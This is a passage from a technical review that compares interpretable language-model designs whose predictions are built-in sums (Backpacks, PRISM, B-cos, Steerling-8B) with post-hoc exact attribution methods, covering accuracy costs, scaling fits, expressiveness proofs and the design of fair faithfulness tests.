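The strength $\gamma$ varies by concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. Unlike an edit to a Backpack's sense vectors, this change passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the logits, so the exact sum doesn't give its full effect.

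Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. They combined the average of each rating using a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
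| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt does, but the text reads worse. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score is slightly below prompting's. The prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model, and further training may have improved prompting too.

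Before mid-training, roughly a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected vectors in training. They added four short phases that inject concept vectors and train the model to activate the matching concept and favour its characteristic words. In a trial on 10 billion tokens, the version with these phases had a quality score of 1.139 and a concept score of 1.244, compared with 0.989 and 1.208 for the version without them. Ordinary further training accounted for most of the improvement in the concept score, raising it from 1.072 to 1.208.

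Suppressing a concept needs an extra step, because every concept vector lowers the logits of some tokens and subtracting the vector raises those logits. When the team subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method therefore pushes the hidden states away from the concept and also lowers the logits of only the tokens the concept favours. The scores in the table cover only steering towards a concept.

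### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept module imposes a small, fixed cost that does not grow with scale. They trained ordinary next-token models and masked diffusion models, with and without the concept module. At each of four compute budgets, they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ that the budget $C$ could buy. Then they fitted a power law:

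$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

For next-token models, the exponent $\alpha$ was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13% and 15%, respectively. For diffusion models, $\alpha$ was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them, so the same increase in compute lowers the loss by 11% and 15%. If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually reach a lower loss than those without.

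That is unlikely, and the paper explains why. The list of concepts is the same at every size, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The small models with concepts do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steep. The fits are good evidence that this overhead shrinks, but they don't establish a fixed penalty, because curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart.

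The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the abstract, unless you count Steerling-8B. The largest compute budget is 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for models with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

A version of the fit that allows for a minimum achievable loss predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. If we treat these numbers as cross-entropies, its perplexity was 12% higher than predicted, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation. But the fit was based on smaller models with concepts, so it doesn't show how much better an ordinary model of this size would have done.

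The company also claims that interpretability improves with scale. In the smaller experiments, concept contribution and the match between labels and favoured tokens both rose with compute, and Steerling-8B came close to the predicted values (0.876 against 0.915 for contribution, and 3.77 against 3.87 for the match). The separation of known and unknown concepts is harder to judge because two fits gave different predictions. The measured overlap was 1.55, where lower is better. The fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, while the fit that uses model size and the amount of text separately, which matches the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. Overlap rose to 2.86 after fine-tuning on instructions.

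### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling-8B comes "within approximately 10%" of the average score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This table shows four of their seven tests. MMLU tests general knowledge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
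|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 72.5 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 70.5 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 11% below them, which fits the claim, but the gap varies widely by model. Steerling-8B is 7% above LLaMA2 and 23% below OLMo 2. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall but would trail both without GSM8K. It is 16% below LLaDA, the other masked diffusion model in the comparison. The other models' scores come mostly from their own reports, so the testing conditions may differ.

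The gap is larger after fine-tuning on instructions. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of five comparable models.

Part of this gap comes from how the model was trained. Madsen and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell during the second half of the main training run because their schedule masked too many words, and mid-training only partly closed the gap with the stronger models. They also used little mathematics and code in the main run. To measure how much the concept module lowers scores at this size, they would need to compare the model with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained the same way, which their benchmark comparison doesn't include.

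## What each kind of sum can and cannot compute

For some of these designs, we can use a few lines of algebra to work out whether a model failed because its design makes the right answer impossible or because training didn't find it. A benchmark score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

### Fixed scores and negation

Suppose a classifier gives every word a fixed score, adds up the scores and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. We want totals of +1 for "good" and "not bad", and −1 for "bad" and "not good". Then "good" must score +1 and "bad" must score −1. But "not" would have to score −2 to make "not good" correct and +2 to make "not bad" correct, so no fixed set of word scores gives all four totals.

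Other totals don't help. Let $b$ be the constant and let $g$, $d$ and $n$ be the scores of "good", "bad" and "not". Then

$$b+g>0>b+n+g \;\Rightarrow\; n<0, \qquad b+d<0<b+n+d \;\Rightarrow\; n>0 .$$

Such a classifier can get at most three of the four texts right. The proof applies to the networks of Agarwal and colleagues if each feature is the presence of one word. Singh and colleagues avoid this limit by giving "not bad" its own score.

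A separate score for each word at each position would work for these four texts, because "good" could have different scores as the first and second word. But adding "very good" and "very bad" brings back the contradiction, because "good" in second position would have to score higher than "bad" after "very" and lower than "bad" after "not".

### How a Backpack gets "not good" right

A Backpack with only one sense per word fails on the same four texts, even though its weights depend on the context. The weights sum to 1 over the positions, so the model's preference for "recommend" over "avoid" is a weighted average of the words' fixed scores. The average for "not good" is negative only if "not" has a negative score, and the average for "not bad" is positive only if "not" has a positive score, so no fixed score for "not" works for both.

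Two senses are enough for this invented example. Both senses of "not" score zero, so their weights do not affect the total.

| Text | Sense 1 of "good" or "bad" | Sense 2 of "good" or "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 × 2 | 1.0 × (−1) | +1.0 |
| bad | 1.0 × (−2) | 1.0 × 1 | −1.0 |
| not good | 0.1 × 2 | 0.9 × (−1) | −0.7 |
| not bad | 0.1 × (−2) | 0.9 × 1 | +0.7 |

This works because "good" has a sense that counts against the word's usual effect, and the context can shift weight towards it.

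Hewitt and colleagues often heard the objection that adding vectors can't handle negation. They reply that if there are at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as there are numbers in the hidden state, a sufficiently complex weighting network could use them as a basis, combining them to produce any other vector. The sense vectors it needs must already be in the text. Asked whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers, they answer "We don't know."

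The basis argument needs a qualification. A basis can produce every vector only if its coefficients can be negative and of any size, and a Backpack's can't. Each sense contributes an average of its vectors in the text, so no choice of weights can raise a logit above

$$\ell_y \le \sum_{s}\max_{j}\, C_s(x_j)^\top E_y .$$

Short texts also limit which outputs the weights can produce. With 16 senses, a text of $n$ tokens has 16($n$ − 1) free weights. The largest Backpack's vectors have 768 dimensions, so changing the weights can't move the output in every direction until the text is 49 tokens long. But training also chooses the sense vectors, so it can make the most useful predictions possible.

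### Repeating one word

There is one limit that no choice of senses or weights removes. If the text is a single word $x$ repeated $n$ times, the output is

$$o_n = \sum_s\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{snj}\Big)C_s(x) = \sum_s C_s(x),$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. A Backpack therefore predicts exactly the same next token after "ha" as after "ha ha ha". The transformer inside it may well keep count, but the count can affect the output only through the weights, and these always add up to 1.

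In a language whose only text is "ha ha ha !", a model that can count could predict every token after the first with certainty. A Backpack has to use one distribution for all three predictions. At best, it gives "ha" a probability of 2/3 and "!" a probability of 1/3, for a perplexity of about 1.9 instead of 1.

This result follows from the equations, not from a reported experiment, and it probably matters little in practice. One different token earlier in the text, even a beginning-of-text marker, removes the restriction, because the weights can then shift between that token and the repeated word.

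Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) use almost the same argument in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* to prove a limit on transformers with one layer and no information about positions. The attention weights in such a transformer also sum to 1, so it gives the same output for "bad bad" as for "bad", whereas each extra "bad" lowers the total in a model with fixed scores. On texts of more than one word, the only additive models this transformer can represent are trivial ones that are constant or depend only on the first word. Fixed scores are therefore not simply a weaker version of attention, since they can count repeated words and this kind of attention can only average.

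The proof leaves out position information, which real transformers have, but Leemann and colleagues report that the mismatch persists in practical models. When they joined two film reviews, BERT's score for the result, unlike a linear model's, was not the sum of its scores for the separate reviews. Position information can't remove a Backpack's repeated-word limit, because it too affects only the weights.

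### Networks without biases

A B-cos unit outputs zero when its input is zero. Doubling the input doubles the output, because the cosine stays the same. A single unit with one positive input therefore can't compute a threshold, such as outputting 1 for temperatures above 38 degrees and 0 for those below. An ordinary network does this with a bias.

Other inputs, however, can replace the missing constant. B-cos image networks receive both $r$ and $1-r$ for each colour value, which always add up to 1. B-cos BERT receives a start marker and an end marker with every text. Removing the biases therefore seems to rule out little in a full network. It mainly makes anything the network uses as a constant appear among the contributions of the inputs.

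A higher $B$ is more restrictive because each unit responds strongly to a narrower range of inputs. This fits the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured on HateXplain at $B = 2.5$.

### What a remainder allows

Basic prototype classifiers have no remainder, but their encoder is an unrestricted network. The encoder could map all positive texts to one point and all negative texts to another, so two prototypes would be enough for any two-class task.

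In PRISM and Steerling-8B, the remainder supplies whatever the other parts miss, so the transformer can still compute everything it could before, even if the prototypes or concept vectors are random. Therefore, no proof like the one for negation can exist for these models. Any drop in accuracy must come from training, where the extra loss terms push the hidden states into shapes that a few prototypes or concepts can describe.

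In experiments by Ley and colleagues on TinyStories, most of the increase in perplexity came with the last few hundredths of coverage. Mild clustering losses brought the prototypes' coverage to 0.942 and raised perplexity by only 0.1%. The strongest clustering brought coverage to 0.997 but raised perplexity by 3%.

The equation of a neural additive model guarantees that the contribution of a patient's age doesn't depend on their blood pressure, but PRISM's equation doesn't guarantee that the prototypes account for any particular share of a prediction. Someone has to measure that share after training. Removing the remainder would give a stronger guarantee, but it would also cause the loss of capability that Madsen and colleagues found in their trial.

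### Measured costs

The last column of this table shows how much higher the additive model's error or perplexity is. For accuracy and AUC, the error is the distance from a perfect score.

| Design | Source | Test | Unrestricted model | Additive model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | Agarwal and colleagues | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | 0.832 | 0.830 | +1% |
| Neural additive model | Agarwal and colleagues | House prices (RMSE) | 0.492 | 0.562 | +14% |
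| Aug-Linear, fixed score per phrase | Singh and colleagues | SST2 reviews (accuracy) | 92.4% | 86.9% | +72% |
| Proto-lm on BERT | Xie and colleagues | MNLI (accuracy) | 84.6% | 84.0% | +4% |
| Backpack, 170M against 124M parameters | Hewitt and colleagues | OpenWebText (perplexity) | 20.2 | 20.1 | −0.5% |
| Backpack, both about 350M | Skianis and colleagues | OpenWebText (perplexity) | 18.02 | 20.48 | +14% |
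| B-cos ResNet-50 | Böhle and colleagues | ImageNet (accuracy) | 76.1% | 75.9% | +1% |
| B-cos BERT | Wang and colleagues | IMDB reviews (accuracy) | 94.1% | 91.0% | +53% |
| PRISM, 1.6B | Ley and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu (perplexity) | 15.24 | 15.96 | +5% |
| PRISM, 1.6B | Ley and colleagues | Nemotron (perplexity) | 15.50 | 17.90 | +15% |
| Steerling-8B, no matched model | Madsen and colleagues | Average of seven tests | 57.8 (six other models) | 51.6 | +15% |

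The percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because the tasks differ and a 15% rise in perplexity isn't comparable to a 15% rise in errors. The two largest increases also have different causes. Aug-Linear can't represent interactions between distant words, so more training wouldn't close its gap. Further pretraining recovered about 60% of the accuracy B-cos BERT had lost, so most of its gap came from the conversion rather than the design.

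### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin's main argument that it doesn't starts from the fact that a finite dataset usually allows many different models to predict almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large, Rudin argues, it often contains at least one model that people can understand.

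The argument is plausible for tables of meaningful features, but a large set of models does not always contain the kind we want. Countless networks classify the four negation texts correctly, but none gives each word a fixed score. A readable model exists once "not bad" is its own feature, so the argument depends heavily on someone finding the right features.

A readable language model that matches today's best model may not match the next one, because the loss of language models keeps falling as developers add compute. On many tabular datasets, by contrast, several methods reach about the same accuracy and then stop improving.

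Ley and colleagues use a more modest version of the argument. Because many models with very different internal structures reach a similar loss, the researchers train for the structure they want. Their TinyStories results support this, but they compare PRISM models only with one another, so they don't show that a PRISM model can match an ordinary transformer.

### Costs in larger models

Madsen and colleagues support their claim of a small, fixed penalty partly with a curve fit that estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Adding concepts lowered this estimate from 1.857 to 1.193 for next-token models and from 2.658 to 1.942 for diffusion models.

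These drops are hard to believe, because adding concepts shouldn't lower the minimum. Both versions were tested on the same kind of text with the same measure, and the remainder lets both compute the same functions. The 90% confidence interval for the 1.193 estimate runs from 0.49 to 1.59. The experiments are evidently too small to determine where the curves level off, so they can't show whether the penalty is fixed or grows slowly.

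PRISM's gap to an ordinary transformer widened slightly with size across the three smaller models, perhaps because the number of prototypes stayed the same while the hidden states grew from 768 to 1,280 numbers. The gap was narrower at the largest size, but that model used different settings.

Backpacks show a less encouraging trend, because their advantage over the transformers inside them shrank as the models got larger. If this continued, a large enough Backpack would predict worse than its transformer alone, but three sizes are too few to be confident in the trend.

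If the scaling exponent that Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary next-token models applies here, making up a 5% gap in perplexity takes about a third more compute, and making up a 15% gap takes more than twice as much. PRISM needed even more on Nemotron, about five times as much text, probably in part because the model itself didn't grow. On FineWeb-Edu, a second pass through the same 10 billion tokens lowered PRISM's perplexity to 14.78, better than the ordinary model's 15.24 after one pass.

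### Removing connections instead

Other researchers make language models easier to understand without requiring their predictions to be sums. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their parameters forced to zero. Each unit then has few connections, so a person can trace what it does.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on the task, so the model relied on them. Researchers can use such a circuit to trace a computation through the layers, whereas PRISM's sum covers only the last step.

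*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single parameters. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70m.

These results don't settle the dispute over accuracy. Comparing models with similar loss shows how much easier the sparse one is to read, but not how much extra size or training it needed to reach that loss. The 2026 paper says only that sparse models retain "some language modeling capability", which suggests they lose a fair amount of it.

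## Built-in sums compared with attribution after training

Most of the designs so far need extra training, and many lose some accuracy. These drawbacks are justified only if the explanations are better than those someone could compute for an ordinary transformer. Several post-hoc methods can now express an ordinary transformer's predictions as exact sums, so exactness alone is not enough to justify the drawbacks.

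### Exact sums for ordinary transformers

In most transformers that generate text, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so the final total is already a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and small networks. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies each term by the output matrix to get its contribution to each logit.

Normalization complicates this because it divides the total by a measure of its own size, and direct logit attribution keeps that divisor at its original value. Suppose the embedding is (1, 0), the first layer adds (2, 1), the second adds (0, 3), and normalization divides by length. The total is (3, 4), with length 5. If a token's row in the output matrix is (1, 2), its logit is 2.2, and the three terms contribute 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting the second layer's contribution leaves 1.0, but the logit without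 that layer would be 1.58, because the remaining total, (3, 1), has length 3.16. The method also doesn't credit the first layer for anything the second layer computed from the first layer's output.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split the logit among the input words instead. At every position in the text, they keep a separate vector for each input word and pass all these vectors through the network. They make each step linear as follows:

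- They keep the attention weights and the normalization divisors that the model computed for the full text.
- They replace each activation function with a straight line through zero, whose slope is the function's output divided by its input.
- They divide each bias $b$ among the words. If word $k$ has the vector $z_k$ at that step, its share is $|b^\top z_k| \,/\, \sum_j |b^\top z_j|$.

For example, suppose a unit receives 3 from one word and −2 from another. The total is 1, which GELU turns into 0.84, so the slope is 0.84 and the words get 2.52 and −1.68.

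B-cos explanations use almost the same calculation, but a B-cos network has no biases to divide up, and its training included alignment pressure.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extend the idea to models that generate text. The parts can be words, attention heads, neurons or directions in the hidden state. DePass also fixes the attention weights and the neurons' activations, but it divides a neuron's output by a different rule. If part $m$ sends $a_m$ to the neuron, its share is

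$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}} .$$

In the example above, DePass would give the two words 0.834 and 0.006. Both methods produce exact sums, but DecompX counts the second word as strong evidence against the neuron's output, while DePass treats it as almost irrelevant. As the equation is written, even a word that contributes 0 to the neuron's input gets a share of the credit, because $e^0 = 1$. If one word contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, those 99 together get 93% of the credit.

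Direct logit attribution, DecompX and DePass all split logits. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, splits a token's probability among the layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability the token would get if the model applied its final normalization and output matrix directly to the hidden state $h$. The contribution of layer $L$ is the change in this reading from the previous layer, so the contributions add up to the total change from a baseline:

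$$c_L = f(h_L) - f(h_{L-1}), \qquad \sum_L c_L = f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{base}}).$$

The name refers to integrated gradients, but the default version needs no gradients, because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two endpoints. The table shows three tokens from an answer by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". The model writes "Hanoi" as two tokens, "H" and "anoi".

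| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| "is" | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |

IG-Lens doesn't hold any part of the network fixed, but it reads each layer as if it were the last. An early layer would get no credit for retrieving the answer in a form that only later layers could use. Nguyen acknowledges this and recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total effect, but that method omits indirect effects too. Nguyen also criticizes an older tool, the logit lens, for giving biased readings of the probability at each layer. Apart from the baseline, IG-Lens subtracts those same readings from one another, so it inherits any bias they have.

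### How well these methods find the important words

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They masked increasing shares of each text, starting with the words an attribution method ranked highest, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability, with a larger drop counting as better.

| Dataset | DecompX | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.627 | 0.416 |
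| MNLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 0.703 | 0.579 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.453 | 0.381 |
| HateXplain (toxic posts) | 0.612 | 0.469 |

Keeping only the top 10% of words in SST-2 reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with DecompX's ranking and by 15.6 points with the best gradient-based ranking.

Part of this lead comes from how the researchers scored the other methods. Those rankings all ignored sign, so a word that counted strongly against the predicted class could rank near the top, and masking it would raise that class's probability. DecompX's contributions have signs, and its scores dropped sharply when the researchers left out the classification head, which also removed the signs. They also excluded LIME and Shapley values as inefficient and unreliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Shapley sampling did about as well as DecompX on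 two of three datasets.

DePass performed better than gradient and attention methods when Hong, Jiang and colleagues removed the top-ranked words from factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". When they kept only the top-ranked words, the methods were about equal, with attention slightly ahead.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it measures whether the model's answers improve. They gave models a question along with false information and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the hidden states. They then used DePass to split the classifier's score among the tokens, and masked the 30% that contributed most to the "untruthful" classification. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% of questions correctly with no added information, 3.3% with the false information, and 59.2% after the masking. With TACS, an earlier method that masks tokens whose own hidden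 states look untruthful, it answered 16.0% correctly. DePass beat TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lost with both Qwen2 models on one of the two datasets.

The largest model in this experiment had 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as Steerling-8B. Exact sums computed after training are therefore available for much larger models than built-in sums are.

Nguyen has not yet tested whether the layers that IG-Lens credits are the ones that matter. Nguyen proposes checking whether removing these layers lowers the probability more than removing other layers does.

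### What a built-in sum still offers

One advantage of Backpacks and PRISM is that their parts are the same in every text, whereas the contributions in DecompX and B-cos models apply only to the text being analyzed.

Ordinary transformers have fixed parts too. The equations in *DePass* show that each neuron in a layer's small network adds the same vector to the residual stream in every context, and only its weight varies. In the last layer, these vectors are much like PRISM prototypes, apart from normalization. But thousands of such neurons may contribute to one prediction in an ordinary model, and ordinary training doesn't encourage any of them to be readable. PRISM trains its prototypes to stay close to real hidden states and uses only a few at a time. Its advantage is therefore mainly that its parts are few enough, and their roles clear enough, to be worth cataloguing.

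Madsen and colleagues emphasize that they trained their model to use its explanatory parts. They contrast this with *probes*, classifiers trained to detect a topic in a finished model's hidden states. A probe can find information that the model never uses. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders find different features when trained from different random starting points. But their list of failures doesn't include exact decompositions such as DecompX, whose terms are part of the model's computation.

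They also raise the deeper problem that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. Their answer is to use the same list of concepts and the same masked baseline in every training run. This keeps the subject of the explanations the same across runs, but two runs could still give the same concept very different contributions. For example, the additive models that Chang and colleagues compared had identical features but still differed in the effect they assigned to race.

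Backpacks have a clearer advantage in editing, because people can calculate beforehand how changing a sense vector will affect the logits on a text. In an ordinary transformer, people can do this only for changes near the output. It is no easier in a B-cos model, because changing a word's embedding also changes the matrix that the whole explanation depends on.

Which approach needs less computation depends on the methods compared. B-cos explanations need far less time and memory than DecompX. DePass keeps one vector for every pair of words, so for a 1,000-word text and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it handles about 4 billion numbers per layer instead of 4 million. But direct logit attribution and IG-Lens need little beyond the hidden states the model has already computed. Converting a model to B-cos can also make other explanation methods slower. In the first version of the B-cos paper,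 Shapley sampling took 70 seconds on B-cos BERT and 37 on ordinary BERT.

### Comparing scores from two networks

Much of the evidence for built-in sums comes from comparing explanations of two different networks. Such a comparison can mislead even when both explanations are perfect.

Suppose two classifiers each give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The first relies entirely on "superb", and masking that word lowers the probability to 0.40. The second uses five words of praise, any four of which are enough, so masking one lowers the probability only to 0.93. Even if the explanations of both classifiers are correct, a test that measures the drop in probability after masking the top word gives the first explanation a score of 0.55 and the second a score of 0.02. The scores differ because the classifiers work differently, so they can't be used to judge which explanation is more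 accurate.

The first version of *B-cos LM* also has scores for several explanations of the same converted BERT. This table gives their comprehensiveness in percentages.

| Explanation of B-cos BERT | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| Input times gradient | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| Attention weights | 33.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
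| Shapley sampling | 15.9 | 36.0 | 39.6 |

The built-in contributions are still best, but they lead by only five or six points on AG News and IMDB. LIME scored 13 to 19 points higher here than on ordinary BERT, although LIME itself was unchanged. Shapley sampling scored surprisingly badly. It estimates the effect of removing words, so it should do well on a test that removes them, as it did on converted RoBERTa. Its settings may have been poorly suited to this network, in which case the table understates what post-hoc methods can do.

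Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. With BERT on HateXplain, DecompX scored 61.2 in tests by Modarressi and colleagues but 44.9 in tests by Wang and colleagues. B-cos BERT scored 59.7, so which method looks better depends on which DecompX score is used.

One remedy is to rescale the scores separately for each network, so that a random ranking of the words scores 0 and the best ranking found by a thorough search scores 1. Both correct explanations in the example above would then score 1.

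### Testing on damaged text

Masking tests also give models kinds of text that they rarely or never saw in training. Modarressi and colleagues replaced words with BERT's mask token because BERT saw this token in pretraining. But BERT's pretraining hides only about 15% of tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues mask up to 90%. Llama was not trained with a mask token, so in its tests on factual prompts, DePass joins the remaining words into a new prompt, which may not be grammatical.

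Wang and colleagues introduced the sequence pointing game partly to avoid this distortion. The game leaves every word in place, but a news classifier has probably seen few texts that switch from sport to technology halfway through. Steerling-8B has an advantage when tokens are masked, because its training included texts with any share of their tokens masked.

There is also very little evidence on how built-in designs compare with one another. Wang and colleagues left out other explainable models at first, partly because of the computation required and partly because they expected only slight improvements on post-hoc methods. They later added Saloss, which changes how a model is trained but doesn't make its predictions sums. Proto-lm, ProtoLens and B-cos BERT all have accuracy scores on IMDB, but there is no common measure of how well their explanations match what they do. Backpacks and PRISM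 have no perplexity scores on the same dataset.

### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study what someone can conclude from an attribution. Their results apply to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

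$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's curve. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a form of Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a person sees only the attributions and has to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near $x$, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". For sufficiently flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

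$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the lowest rates of correct answers over all models that fit one claim and over all models that fit the other. Guessing at random already reaches 1.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let $x = 1$ and let the baseline be 0, so completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose two models both output 0.5 at 0 and at 1, but one model's curve is rising at 1 and the other's is falling. Both attributions are zero. The attribution compares only the outputs at the two points, so it doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling at either one.

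This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the feature had much effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image result may be less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel rarely has much effect.

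A neural additive model avoids this limit because it shows a whole curve for each feature, not because its sums are built in. Its contributions are still complete and linear, since each curve averages zero over the training data. If a patient's age adds 0.8 to the predicted risk, that number alone doesn't show whether the risk is rising or falling at that age. The plotted curve does, because it gives the model's response at every age.

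The theorem doesn't directly cover B-cos explanations, which depend on a network's internal weights and not just on its outputs. But readers can draw the same wrong conclusions from them. Take a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (0.28, 0.96) and input (4, 3). The output is 3.2, of which the first input contributes 0.90. If the first input rises from 4 to 7.2, the output falls to 3.07, because the angle between the input and weight vectors grows and its cosine drops from 0.8 to 0.63. A positive contribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the output.

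In Backpacks, PRISM and Steerling-8B, the logits are linear in the weights of the parts, and linear models are an exception to the theorem. The sum therefore gives the exact effect on the logits of halving one part's weight while everything else stays the same, but not the effect of changing a word in the text, because that changes the weights.

The theorem also assumes that features can take more than a few values, so it doesn't apply to whether a word is present or absent. Attributions can still mislead in that case. In the earlier toy classifier, integrated gradients and Shapley values give "awful" and "dreadful" 0.5 each, but deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough.

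Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and then running the model on many altered inputs. If at least a tenth of a feature's possible values would reveal an effect, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of finding such a value. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together, reaching about 20,000 in their example with ten pixels.

### A fair test

The agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues can serve as the basis for a test that applies equally to built-in and post-hoc explanations. For each intervention, a tester uses only the explanation to predict the change in a logit, $\hat\Delta\ell$. The tester then runs the altered model, letting it recompute everything, and measures the actual change, $\Delta\ell$. The error is $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell|$.

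The earlier Backpack example, in which "river bank" favoured "flooded" over "loan", shows why the choice of intervention matters. These are the changes in the difference between the two logits:

| Intervention | Predicted from the sum | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve sense 2 of "river" | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Delete "river" from the text | −5.10 | −7.05 | 1.95 |

The same sum predicts the first change perfectly but misses more than a quarter of the second. DecompX would also look perfect in a test that removed a word's vectors while keeping the attention weights frozen. A test that holds fixed the same things as the method only checks the method's arithmetic. Testers should therefore choose the interventions before they see any explanations, and include those that users care about, such as replacing a word, removing a topic or editing a fact.

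The models should also have seen similar changes in training, because otherwise a large error may only reflect how unfamiliar the altered texts are. For word deletion, this could mean fine-tuning every model on texts with randomly masked words. Simple baselines could predict no change, or the average effect of masking that word in other texts. An explanation that doesn't predict better than these baselines isn't useful for this purpose, even if its contributions add up exactly.

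To compare designs, researchers would train a Backpack, a B-cos model, a PRISM model and an ordinary transformer on the same text with the same compute. They would apply DecompX or DePass to the ordinary transformer and report each model's perplexity and prediction errors. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. DePass's test with false information comes fairly close, since its researchers used the explanation to choose an intervention and then measured the result, but they predicted only that masking would help, not by how much.

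## Why an exact sum can leave a prediction unexplained

### Any vectors will do if there is a remainder

We can write a hidden state as an exact sum of arbitrary vectors, as long as one of the terms is a remainder. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and a token's row in the output matrix is (1, 0.5), so the token's logit is 3 + 2 = 5. If we pick the vector (10, −2) at random and call it "gardening", it contributes 10 − 1 = 9 to the logit. The remainder is (−7, 6), which contributes −7 + 3 = −4. The total is exactly 5, and "gardening" looks like the main reason for the prediction even though we chose its vector at random.

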